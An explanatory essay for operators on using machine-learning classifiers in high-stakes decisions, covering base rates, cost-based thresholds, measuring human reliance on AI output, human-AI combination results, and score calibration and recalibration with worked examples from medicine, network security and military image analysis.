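# What operators need to know about machine-learning classifiers in high-stakes decisions: calibration, uncertainty, sensitivity and explanation

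## The decision an operator makes with a classifier's output

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as a chest X-ray, a record of network traffic or a frame of drone video, to one of a fixed set of classes. There may be only two classes, such as "disease" and "no disease". Hospitals, banks, security teams, welfare offices and armies use classifiers to sort more cases than their staff could examine unaided. In most serious uses, a person called the operator considers the output alongside any other available information, and makes the decision or answers for it. The operator therefore needs to be able to tell a correct output from a wrong one.

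### From labelled cases to a label

Developers train a modern classifier to distinguish tanks from trucks by giving it example images instead of writing rules. They collect the images, and people label each one with the right class. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make its outputs match the labels as often as possible. At each step, the model uses an image's pixels to compute a total for every class. The program measures how far those totals are from the right answer and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the collection, the developers test the model on images they held back.

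The examples therefore specify what a classifier should do, as written requirements do for ordinary software. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes machine-learning components as "specified by their training data". Good examples are expensive. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the government, planned to buy more than $700 million worth of labelling, according to its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

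For a new image, the trained model computes a total for each class, and a final step converts the totals into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the total is 2 for "tank" and 0 for "truck", the usual conversion raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each total, giving 7.39 and 1, and divides each of these numbers by their sum. The resulting scores are 0.88 and 0.12. Many products display the score as the classifier's "confidence".

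A threshold then turns the score into a label or an alarm, such as "tank" if the score is above the threshold and nothing if it is below. The threshold is set separately from training, and often nobody chooses it deliberately. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, gives the default for two classes as 0.5 and warns that this is most likely not the best value for the task. The default has some rationale, because standard training methods aim for as many correct labels as possible. That aim treats every error as equally bad, and Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it implies a threshold of 0.5.

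### Three operators

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates advised decision-making with a hospital doctor who must decide whether to place a patient in a special outpatient programme that is effective but costly. A classifier predicts whether the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days and makes a recommendation, which the doctor accepts or overrides.

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's network for intruders. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts generated over four years at one such centre, in an American supercomputing facility. A team of nine faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 software dealt with some automatically. Hand-written rules produced these alerts, not a trained classifier, but in both cases an analyst has to decide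 whether to believe the output.

Military image analysts work with systems such as Maven, a Pentagon project begun in 2017 that detects and labels objects in drone video and satellite images. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, finds little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty, even though analysts there are personally responsible for judgments that may influence military action. Analysts also have little time. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the agency's director told a conference that Army leaders wanted units to choose and dismiss targets at a rate of 1,000 decisions an hour. Even if a team of twenty shared the work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

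NGA says Maven has contributed models whose detection performance is improving towards or beyond that of humans, but better detection does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that introducing Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim.

### Why most alarms can be false

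Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 cases, of which 1% (the base rate) are positive, meaning they belong to the class the operator is looking for. The classifier correctly flags 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 5% of the negatives.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 (about 15%) are correct. False alarms outnumber true ones even though the classifier is working as intended, because 5% of the very large group without the disease is more people than 90% of the small group with it. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The classifier is right on 95% of all cases, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right on 99%. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same classifier produces 1,800 true alarms and 400 false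 ones, so 82% of its alarms are correct.

People tend to overestimate how often a positive result is correct when the condition is rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is correct for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson also describes a small computer network that writes a million log entries a day, with two intrusions that leave ten entries each. A detector that caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless entry in 100,000 would be right in 66% of its alarms. At 100 false alarms a day, the figure falls to about 2%. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore such a system, but the evidence came from studies of plant control rooms because nobody had yet run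 the experiment in computer security. When Yang and colleagues measured actual alerts, they could connect only 0.01% with a successful attack, a smaller share than in Axelsson's hypothetical example.

The absence of an alarm also needs careful interpretation. In the table, a case without an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being positive, which is reassuring about that case, but the ten missed cases are a tenth of all the positives. At the supercomputing centre, network alerts did not reveal four of the eleven successful attacks in the four years.

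The base rate also affects what a score means. Developers who want to detect a rare class often train on a collection with a much larger share of positives than the operator will see. Elkan derived the correction, which is easiest to follow in odds. The operator multiplies the odds that the score implies by the odds of a positive in the setting of use, then divides by the odds of a positive in the training collection. A score of 0.9 implies odds of 9 to 1. If half the training cases were positive and 1% of real cases are, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/99), or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 8.3%. The correction assumes that positives and negatives each look the same in both settings and that only their proportions differ.

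### The chance at which to act

An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be worth acting on. Let p be the chance that the case is positive, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (acting on a negative) and C_FN the cost of a miss (failing to act on a positive). Each cost is the extra loss compared with the right decision for that case. An operator who acts loses C_FP with probability 1 − p, and one who does nothing loses C_FN with probability p. Acting is the better bet when

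p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

and rearranging gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%, the software default. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, acting on all 585 alarms above causes 495 units, because 495 of them are false. Ignoring them all misses 90 real cases and causes 90 × 9, or 810 units, so the operator should act on the alarms even though most are false.

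The threshold can change from one case to the next. In an example of Elkan's, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. Approving an honest payment earns the bank 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 34%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. It can be rational to refuse a large payment even when it is very probably legitimate.

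Pauker and Kassirer set out a version of the rule for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). This is the same formula, with H as the harm from a false alarm and B as the benefit lost through a miss. They also allowed for a third choice, ordering another test, and derived two thresholds for it. Under their rule, the doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further testing above the upper one, and tests in between.

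Clinicians have not widely adopted the threshold model. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, report that its thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from those doctors use. They say this is partly because the original model left out what patients care about. In their revised formula, the threshold doubles if a patient gives twice as much weight to the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. This is a fair objection to any weighting of harms that a developer fixes in advance. It is a weaker objection to the rule itself, which often leads to the same decision even when the inputs are rough. If a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm rather than nine, the threshold falls only from 10% to 5%, and a case with a 60% chance is above both.

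A label alone hides the score that an operator needs to compare with the threshold for acting. If the classifier's cut-off is 0.5, a patient scored 0.3 appears on the doctor's screen as "low risk", though a doctor working to a 10% threshold ought to act. Similarly, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both produce the label "tank". An image analyst could reasonably send a drone for a second look in either case. But if hitting the wrong vehicle is nineteen times as bad as letting a tank go, the threshold for a strike is 95%, and only the score of 0.99 meets it. The label may also be too coarse for the action. Pierson notes that "tank" is often enough for general analysis, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian-made models, because the difference has legal and escalation consequences.

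Whoever set the cut-off has decided for the operator, perhaps without noticing, how much each kind of error matters. Operators who see the score can make that judgment themselves, but they can use the score as the probability p only if it is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the cases scored 0.8 belong to the class.

### What the operator knows

If the score were always a sound estimate of p and the costs were fixed, a few lines of code could apply the rule without an operator. One reason to keep an operator is accountability, but the more usual reason is that the operator has information the classifier lacks. In Bansal and colleagues' example, the doctor may know whether the patient takes the prescribed medicine, which the electronic record omits. The classifier, in turn, may use the latest test results and trends that the doctor has not seen.

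Security analysts rely heavily on knowledge that the detector doesn't have. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed analysts and found that many of the alarms analysts call false are "benign triggers", where the system has correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For instance, an old version of Java sets off an alert, but the staff know that an old application still needs it. Benign triggers made up 49% of alerts in the supercomputing centre's data. A better detector of the same pattern would not remove them, because the traffic doesn't show the organisation's reason.

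In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) observed analysts using this knowledge. Twelve full-time analysts had half an hour to judge six real cases from their own security operations centre. In one case, a machine was probing the network for weak points, as an intruder would, but the centre's asset database identified it as the company's own scanner running a scheduled check. The researchers rated the case as trivial with that context and as needing real investigation without it. All twelve analysts judged it correctly.

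Participants made the correct decision 83% of the time across the six cases, but they gave a valid explanation for only 22 of the 60 correct decisions. Some admitted relying on a sense of what looked normal. Many complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. The percentages are rough because there were only twelve participants, all from one centre. Still, an operator's extra information helps only if they can find it before the decision is due.

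### Five questions

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues warn in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that people may defer too much to a system if they cannot tell when to trust it and when to overrule it. Whether an operator should trust or overrule a single output depends on the answers to five questions.

1. How often is this score right? The cost rule calls for the share of past cases with this score that turned out positive, at the base rate the operator actually faces.

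2. Does that hold for this case? Bansal and colleagues had online workers inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from a classifier named Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice lost 16, so acceptance paid only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. In one version Marvin erred on every small circle and on nothing else. An average success rate was no help there. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to see that colour was irrelevant.

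3. Would a small change have altered the output? A slightly different camera angle, or a model trained on a slightly different set of patients, might have put the score on the other side of the threshold.

4. What drove it? A "tank" label that rests on the outline of a turret deserves more weight than one that rests on the muddy field around the vehicle.

5. What do I know that was not in the input? The patient has stopped taking the tablets, or the suspicious machine is the company's own scanner.

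## When relying on a classifier is appropriate

An operator who could answer those five questions for every case would know when to follow the classifier and when to overrule it. To find out how close real operators come to this, researchers need to measure what operators do and compare it with a standard for what they should have done.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's belief that the classifier will help, while reliance is the act of adopting its output. Trust and reliance do not always go together, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. People may put great trust in a system because it agrees with them, and people who distrust a system may still have to use it.

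Trust is easier to measure than reliance, because researchers can ask operators how much they trust a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 health-care studies, of which 57 measured trust, and 41 of those used self-reports. But operators who catch the system's errors and operators who have stopped looking for them can both report high trust.

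### The four outcomes

Measures of reliance start from what the operator did with an output and whether the output was right.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| Operator rejects | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

The table doesn't show whether the AI changed the operator's decision. An operator who accepts a correct label may have reached the same answer alone. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask for a decision both before and after the participant sees the output, which lets researchers compute two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

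*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish experiment in which 259 primary-care physicians and medical students looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and judged whether each eardrum was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind it. They then saw the same images with probabilities from a fictitious AI system. Its top suggestion was right for 18 images and wrong for three.

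Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three images with wrong advice it fell from 41% to 25%. Participants had first diagnosed these images correctly 322 times and gave up 174 of those diagnoses, so their relative self-reliance was 46%. Their average confidence on these images stayed at 3.2 on a six-point scale even though their accuracy fell.

### Comparing people with a rational user

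These participants look too trusting, but anyone who had accepted every suggestion would have scored 86%, well above the average of 75%. If a participant knew that the system was right 86% of the time but couldn't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, accepting all of them would be the best available policy. The three resulting errors would be bad luck, but the usual measures would still count them as overreliance.

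An operator has to decide before knowing the outcome, so they can only choose the option with the better expected outcome. This is why it can be right to act on an alarm with a 15% chance of being correct, and why it is unfair to judge the decision by hindsight.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a different standard in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare people with a rational user who sees the same information and knows how often the person and the AI are each right, given that information. Their measure covers only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, because accepting the AI's answer shows little about reliance when the two agree. They define the reliance level as the share of these disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, and the appropriate level as the share in which the rational user would.

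Suppose an image analyst and a classifier disagree about 100 vehicles. There are only two possible labels, so either the analyst or the classifier is right each time.

| Image | Disagreements | Classifier right | Analyst right | Analyst accepts classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 48 | 12 | 50 |
| Blurred | 40 | 12 | 28 | 30 |

Always following the classifier gives 60 correct labels and always ignoring it gives 40, so the baseline is 60, the better of the two. A rational user follows the classifier on clear images and the analyst on blurred ones, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 correct labels. Having both sources therefore yields at most 16 more correct labels than the baseline. The rational user still makes 24 errors. In hindsight, 12 would count as overreliance and 12 as underreliance.

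The analyst accepts 80 of the classifier's labels, where the rational user would accept 60. If the analyst chooses at random within each kind of image, the expected number of correct labels is 58, slightly worse than never overruling the classifier. Accepting the best 80 labels (those for all the clear images and 20 blurred ones) would give 68. The analyst therefore gets 18 fewer correct labels than the rational user, 8 from accepting too often and 10 from accepting in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide the 8 and the 10 by 16, the number of correct labels the rational user gains over never overruling the classifier. This gives a "reliance loss" of 0.5 and a "discrimination loss" of about 0.63, where discrimination means the analyst's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

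The two losses call for different remedies. Telling the analyst to be more sceptical could recover the 8 labels, but recovering the other 10 requires the analyst to learn that the classifier does badly on blurred images. Guo and colleagues found the second problem when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Most of the participants' loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. They also accepted it more often than a rational user would, as the original researchers had suspected, but this accounted for little of the loss.

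The rational user is a demanding standard because it knows frequencies that the participants may not have been told. Guo and colleagues also estimated its performance from the experiments' own data, mainly with a method that gives an upper limit, though they report that a more cautious method supported the same conclusions. Their approach avoids counting bad luck as a participant's error, but it can still count a lack of information as one.

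### Experts who follow wrong outputs

Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. Three recent studies, two of them with medical professionals, tested what happens when the advice is wrong.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients with an experimental drug. An AI label described half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive, but the label did not predict who would benefit. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, yet they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second,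 although the correct rating for both was 50.

The label looked accurate because physicians followed it. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" group would recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of the "highly sensitive" group got the drug. To detect this, a physician had to compare recovery rates among the treated patients in each group.

The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, removed that difficulty by using a drug that did nothing, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the "barely sensitive" group, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. In the "barely sensitive" group, the average physician saw about 11 treated and 19 untreated patients recover at the same rate, which should have made a large benefit seem unlikely.

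Vinas and colleagues concede that some deference may have been reasonable, since the disease was invented and the physicians knew nothing about the AI's record. That justifies the physicians' early decisions better than their final ratings. The experiments had no group that saw the same labels from another source, so they do not show that physicians deferred because the labels came from an AI. In the first experiment, physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability did not significantly predict how often they gave the drug, which supports treating trust and reliance as separate.

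In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI system and its errors were real. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one common kind of DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

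In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side when the AI was also wrong. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the right side when the AI was correct. The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, so the chance of following the AI when it is wrong must be higher. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 switches may also reflect ordinary inconsistency. On average, the AI improved the estimates. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

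The experts had only ten seconds per image for half the images. Harmful switches were equally common with and without the time limit (19 in 280), but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. Because there were so few cases, Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. They found that time pressure produced a statistically significant increase in how far experts moved towards the AI's estimate, from 0.48 to 0.54, where 0 means ignoring the estimate and 1 means adopting it. A rational person would move about halfway towards the estimate of an independent and equally good adviser, so the movement alone is not evidence of bias.

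Besides accepting or rejecting a classifier's output, operators can often withhold judgment and seek more information. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, and the researchers had picked questions that it nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without the AI and 6% with access to it. In another, access more than doubled participants' confidence, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

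Financial incentives helped only a little. When a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and people saw a reminder before each question, they declined to answer 41% of the time without the AI and 8% with it. The result was similar when the advice appeared without their asking.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that such a drop cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but this judges the participants' decisions by hindsight. Under those payments, answering pays more on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, and participants might reasonably have expected an AI system to know about films. Answering film trivia with a chatbot is also quite different from reading a classifier's output. Still, the experiments give reason to worry that a label on the screen will discourage an operator from ordering the extra test, even when the label is wrong.

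### Can operators learn quickly when to trust?

Most physicians did not learn that a label was worthless even after sixty patients with immediate feedback, and some operators get less practice than that. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) consider military coalitions that form at short notice, where an analyst may have to use another country's classifier for the first time during an operation. They argue that the analyst could still learn quickly when to trust it. Their argument can be set out in six premises.

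1. People and AI systems work well together only if people's trust matches the system's actual reliability, case by case.
2. Operators in a new coalition cannot achieve this through practice, because the systems are unfamiliar and conditions keep changing.
3. They therefore need information that arrives with each output.
4. An explanation of the output shows them what the system has learned, including any misleading cues.
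5. An estimate of the system's uncertainty shows them where its training has left gaps.
6. Operators can understand this information quickly and adjust their trust in the right direction.

If all six hold, a system that explains its outputs and reports its uncertainty allows what Tomsett and colleagues call rapid trust calibration. In their example, an explanation shows that a classifier identified a vehicle mainly by its camouflage. The analyst doubts the label because she knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles. A second vehicle has a pattern that was absent from the training images. An explanation alone might mislead the analyst in this case, but the classifier also reports high uncertainty, so she knows to be careful.

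The first premise should be amended to say that operators have to know their own reliability as well as the system's. If an output has a 70% chance of being right, an operator who would be right 60% of the time alone should accept it, but one who would be right 90% of the time should reject it. The second premise is plausible, since the worker in Bansal and colleagues' study needed about 45 rounds to learn one simple error pattern. The third mostly follows, although whoever tested the system could also give operators useful warnings in advance.

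The last three premises need evidence. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that many explanations of neural networks are hard to validate and that some fail basic checks. They also say that estimates of uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs depend on the developers' assumptions and are difficult to evaluate. They cite a survey on the sixth premise, but it found no systematic studies of how this kind of uncertainty affects decisions, and they ran no experiment themselves. Their example works because the analyst already knows about the enemy's paint, and an analyst who didn't might find the same explanation reassuring.

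*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten gave participants the right answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both, the combination tended to do better, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result. If feedback is the cause, explanations may help only after operators have had time to check them against outcomes, and operators in a new coalition would not have had that time.

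### Should the weaker human step aside?

If operators struggle to spot a classifier's errors, an organisation might do better to let either the operator or the classifier decide alone, whichever is more accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis often cited for this view, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

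When people outperformed the AI, the combination of the two did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which one research team used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
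| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Later syntheses found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The analysis covers generative AI and excludes simple classifiers, so it shows that the pattern extends to newer systems but adds no direct evidence about classifiers. In health care, Strong and colleagues found that 76 of 87 studies comparing clinicians with and without AI reported a benefit, but they note that teams seldom did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

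AI can also outperform people by a wide margin. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, asks questions and orders tests before it names a disease. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 21 physicians in the comparison solved 19.9%, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. That restriction may account for part of the gap.

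These results make a serious case for letting the AI decide when it is more accurate than the operator on every recognisable kind of case and the operator has no extra information. Higher average accuracy does not establish either condition. The classifier in the example above was right in most of its disagreements with the analyst but wrong in most of those about blurred images. Experiments also tend to give people and AI the same information, whereas a security analyst can check whether a suspicious machine is the company's own scanner. An organisation that removes its operators also loses people who might notice when conditions change and the classifier begins to fail.

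An intermediate option is to give the person and the classifier the parts of the task that each does better. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 analysis, division of labour was also associated with better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory.

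### When the combination beats both

When there are only two labels, an operator who overrides the classifier either corrects an error or creates one. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the operator and classifier together therefore do better than the classifier alone only if more than half the overrides are right. Likewise, they do better than the operator alone only if more than half of the operator's switches to the classifier's label are right. Rosbach and colleagues' experts did not meet this second condition at the 25% cut-off, where they made 29 helpful switches and 38 harmful ones.

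Passing both tests requires people and the AI to make different mistakes. In the bird task, people were wrong on 19% of images and the AI on 27%. If those errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5% of images (0.19 × 0.27), and someone who always chose the correct answer when either gave it would score about 95%. The participants reached 90%. If people had been wrong only on images that the AI also got wrong, choosing between the two answers could not have been more accurate than people alone.

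How often an operator must be right to justify overriding a classifier depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, an operator who acts without an alarm needs to be right more than one time in ten, while one who dismisses an alarm needs to be right more than nine times in ten.

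## What a calibrated score promises and what it does not

An operator who is thinking of overriding a classifier has to compare their own chance of being right with the classifier's. The score looks like the classifier's chance, but it is only a number that training has produced, and cases scored 0.9 may turn out positive much less than 90% of the time. A classifier is calibrated if, for every score b that it gives,

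P(Y = 1 | score = b) = b.

Here Y is 1 for a case that belongs to the class and 0 for one that does not, and the bar means "among cases where". So among cases with a given score, the share that belongs to the class equals that score.

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, note that training discourages confident mistakes on the training cases but does not necessarily produce calibrated scores. Once a large network labels nearly all the training cases correctly, it can reduce the training penalty further just by raising its scores, so the scores need not match its success rate on new images.

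### Measuring the gap

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images "tank". It gives 600 of them a score of 0.9, and 450 of these (75%) show tanks. It gives the other 400 a score of 0.6, and 240 of these (60%) show tanks.

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the actual share of positives on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. The images scored 0.6 are on it, but those scored 0.9 are 15 percentage points below it, so the classifier is overconfident about them. Points above the diagonal would show underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents, so it needs those counts beside it.

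Real classifiers give thousands of different scores. Developers therefore sort cases into bins, such as all scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare each bin's average score with its share of positives. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share positive in bin − average score in bin|.

For the tank images this is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, suggest that high-risk users may care more about the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here. An analyst looking at a score of 0.9 faces that gap, whatever the average is. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold for acting is 80%, so an analyst taking the scores at face value would act on all 600 images scored 0.9. The 150 false alarms would cause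 150 × 4 = 600 units of harm, whereas ignoring all 600 images would cause 450, one for each miss.

### The Brier score and its three parts

ECE measures only whether the scores match the frequencies. The Brier score also reflects discrimination, or how well the scores separate positives from negatives. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, so lower is better. A tank scored 0.9 adds (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and a truck scored 0.9 adds (0 − 0.9)², or 0.81. The average over the 1,000 images is 0.222.

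The Brier score rewards honesty. If a case has a chance p of being positive and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

When every case in a bin has the same score, the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The base rate among the tank images is 69%.

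| Part | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Squared gap between score and actual share | 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0² | 0.0135 |
| Resolution | Squared distance of each share from the base rate | 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² | 0.0054 |
| Uncertainty | How unpredictable outcomes are at this base rate | 0.69 × 0.31 | 0.2139 |

The name "reliability" is misleading, because a high value is bad. Resolution should be high, since that means outcomes actually occur at different frequencies for different scores.

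Giving every image a score of 0.69 would yield a Brier score of 0.2139, which beats the classifier's 0.222. The classifier does separate more likely tanks from less likely ones, but its overconfidence raises the Brier score by more than this separation lowers it. Perfect recalibration would remove the 0.0135 due to miscalibration and bring the Brier score down to 0.2085.

### Recalibration

Developers can often improve a model's calibration without retraining it. They run the model on a fresh set of labelled cases, called a calibration set, and fit a rule that converts its scores into better calibrated ones.

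Temperature scaling divides each class's total by a single number, T, before the software converts the totals to scores. With two classes, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75, the share of those images that show tanks. But a single number can't lower the high scores without also lowering the middling ones. A score of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 1.22 to 1, or 0.55. Those scores were calibrated before and are now five points too low. ECE still falls from 0.09 to 0.02, so a developer who looked only at ECE would think the scaling had worked. Fitting T to the 1,000 images by the usual method gives about 1.94, which has nearly the same effect.

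Platt scaling multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one adjustable number, a, and then adds another, b. With a = 0.39 and b = 0.25, it maps 0.9 to 0.75 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. It can fit these data perfectly because they contain only two different scores. With more scores, it works well only if the errors follow the S-shaped curve that the formula assumes.

Isotonic regression fits a set of steps to the calibration cases without assuming a particular curve, requiring only that a higher original score never gets a lower recalibrated one. Here it also gives 0.75 and 0.60. If 80% of the images scored 0.6 had shown tanks, the lower score would have had the higher share of tanks, and isotonic regression would have given all 1,000 images the pooled share of 77%. This flexibility makes the steps follow chance variation when there are few calibration cases.

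No recalibration method is best in every case. In an example with US census data, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports that Platt scaling raised a measure of calibration error across groups from 0.05 to 0.41, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.03. Platt scaling also made overall calibration much worse, which suggests that the curve it fits was the wrong shape for that model. Developers should therefore check a recalibrated classifier on cases not used for training or recalibration.

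These methods correct the scores without adding information about any case. Even after a perfect correction, the tank classifier gives each image a score of either 75% or 60%. An analyst whose threshold for acting is 70% will act only on the images scored 75%. One whose threshold is 50% will act on every image, and one whose threshold is 90% will act on none.

### Calibrated scores that mislead

A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated. If 1% of patients have a disease and every patient gets a score of 0.01, 1% of the patients scored 0.01 have it. But these scores are useless for choosing whom to treat, because they do not depend on the patient's data, as *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) points out. A doctor who treats only patients scored at 0.10 or higher would treat nobody. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris,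 Bench and colleagues, 2026), which concerns medical signals from devices such as smartwatches, therefore recommends making predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

A score can also be calibrated overall but wrong for every group it covers. Suppose 200 patients have a score of 0.7, half of them from group A and half from group B, and that 80% of group A and 60% of group B have the disease. Overall, 140 of the 200 have it, so the score is calibrated. A surgeon who operates only when the chance of disease is above 75% should operate only on group A, but a surgeon who relies on the score will operate on neither group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example, in which a lender assigns every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The scores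 are perfectly calibrated for that community, but its creditworthy members are still harmed because their scores are too low.

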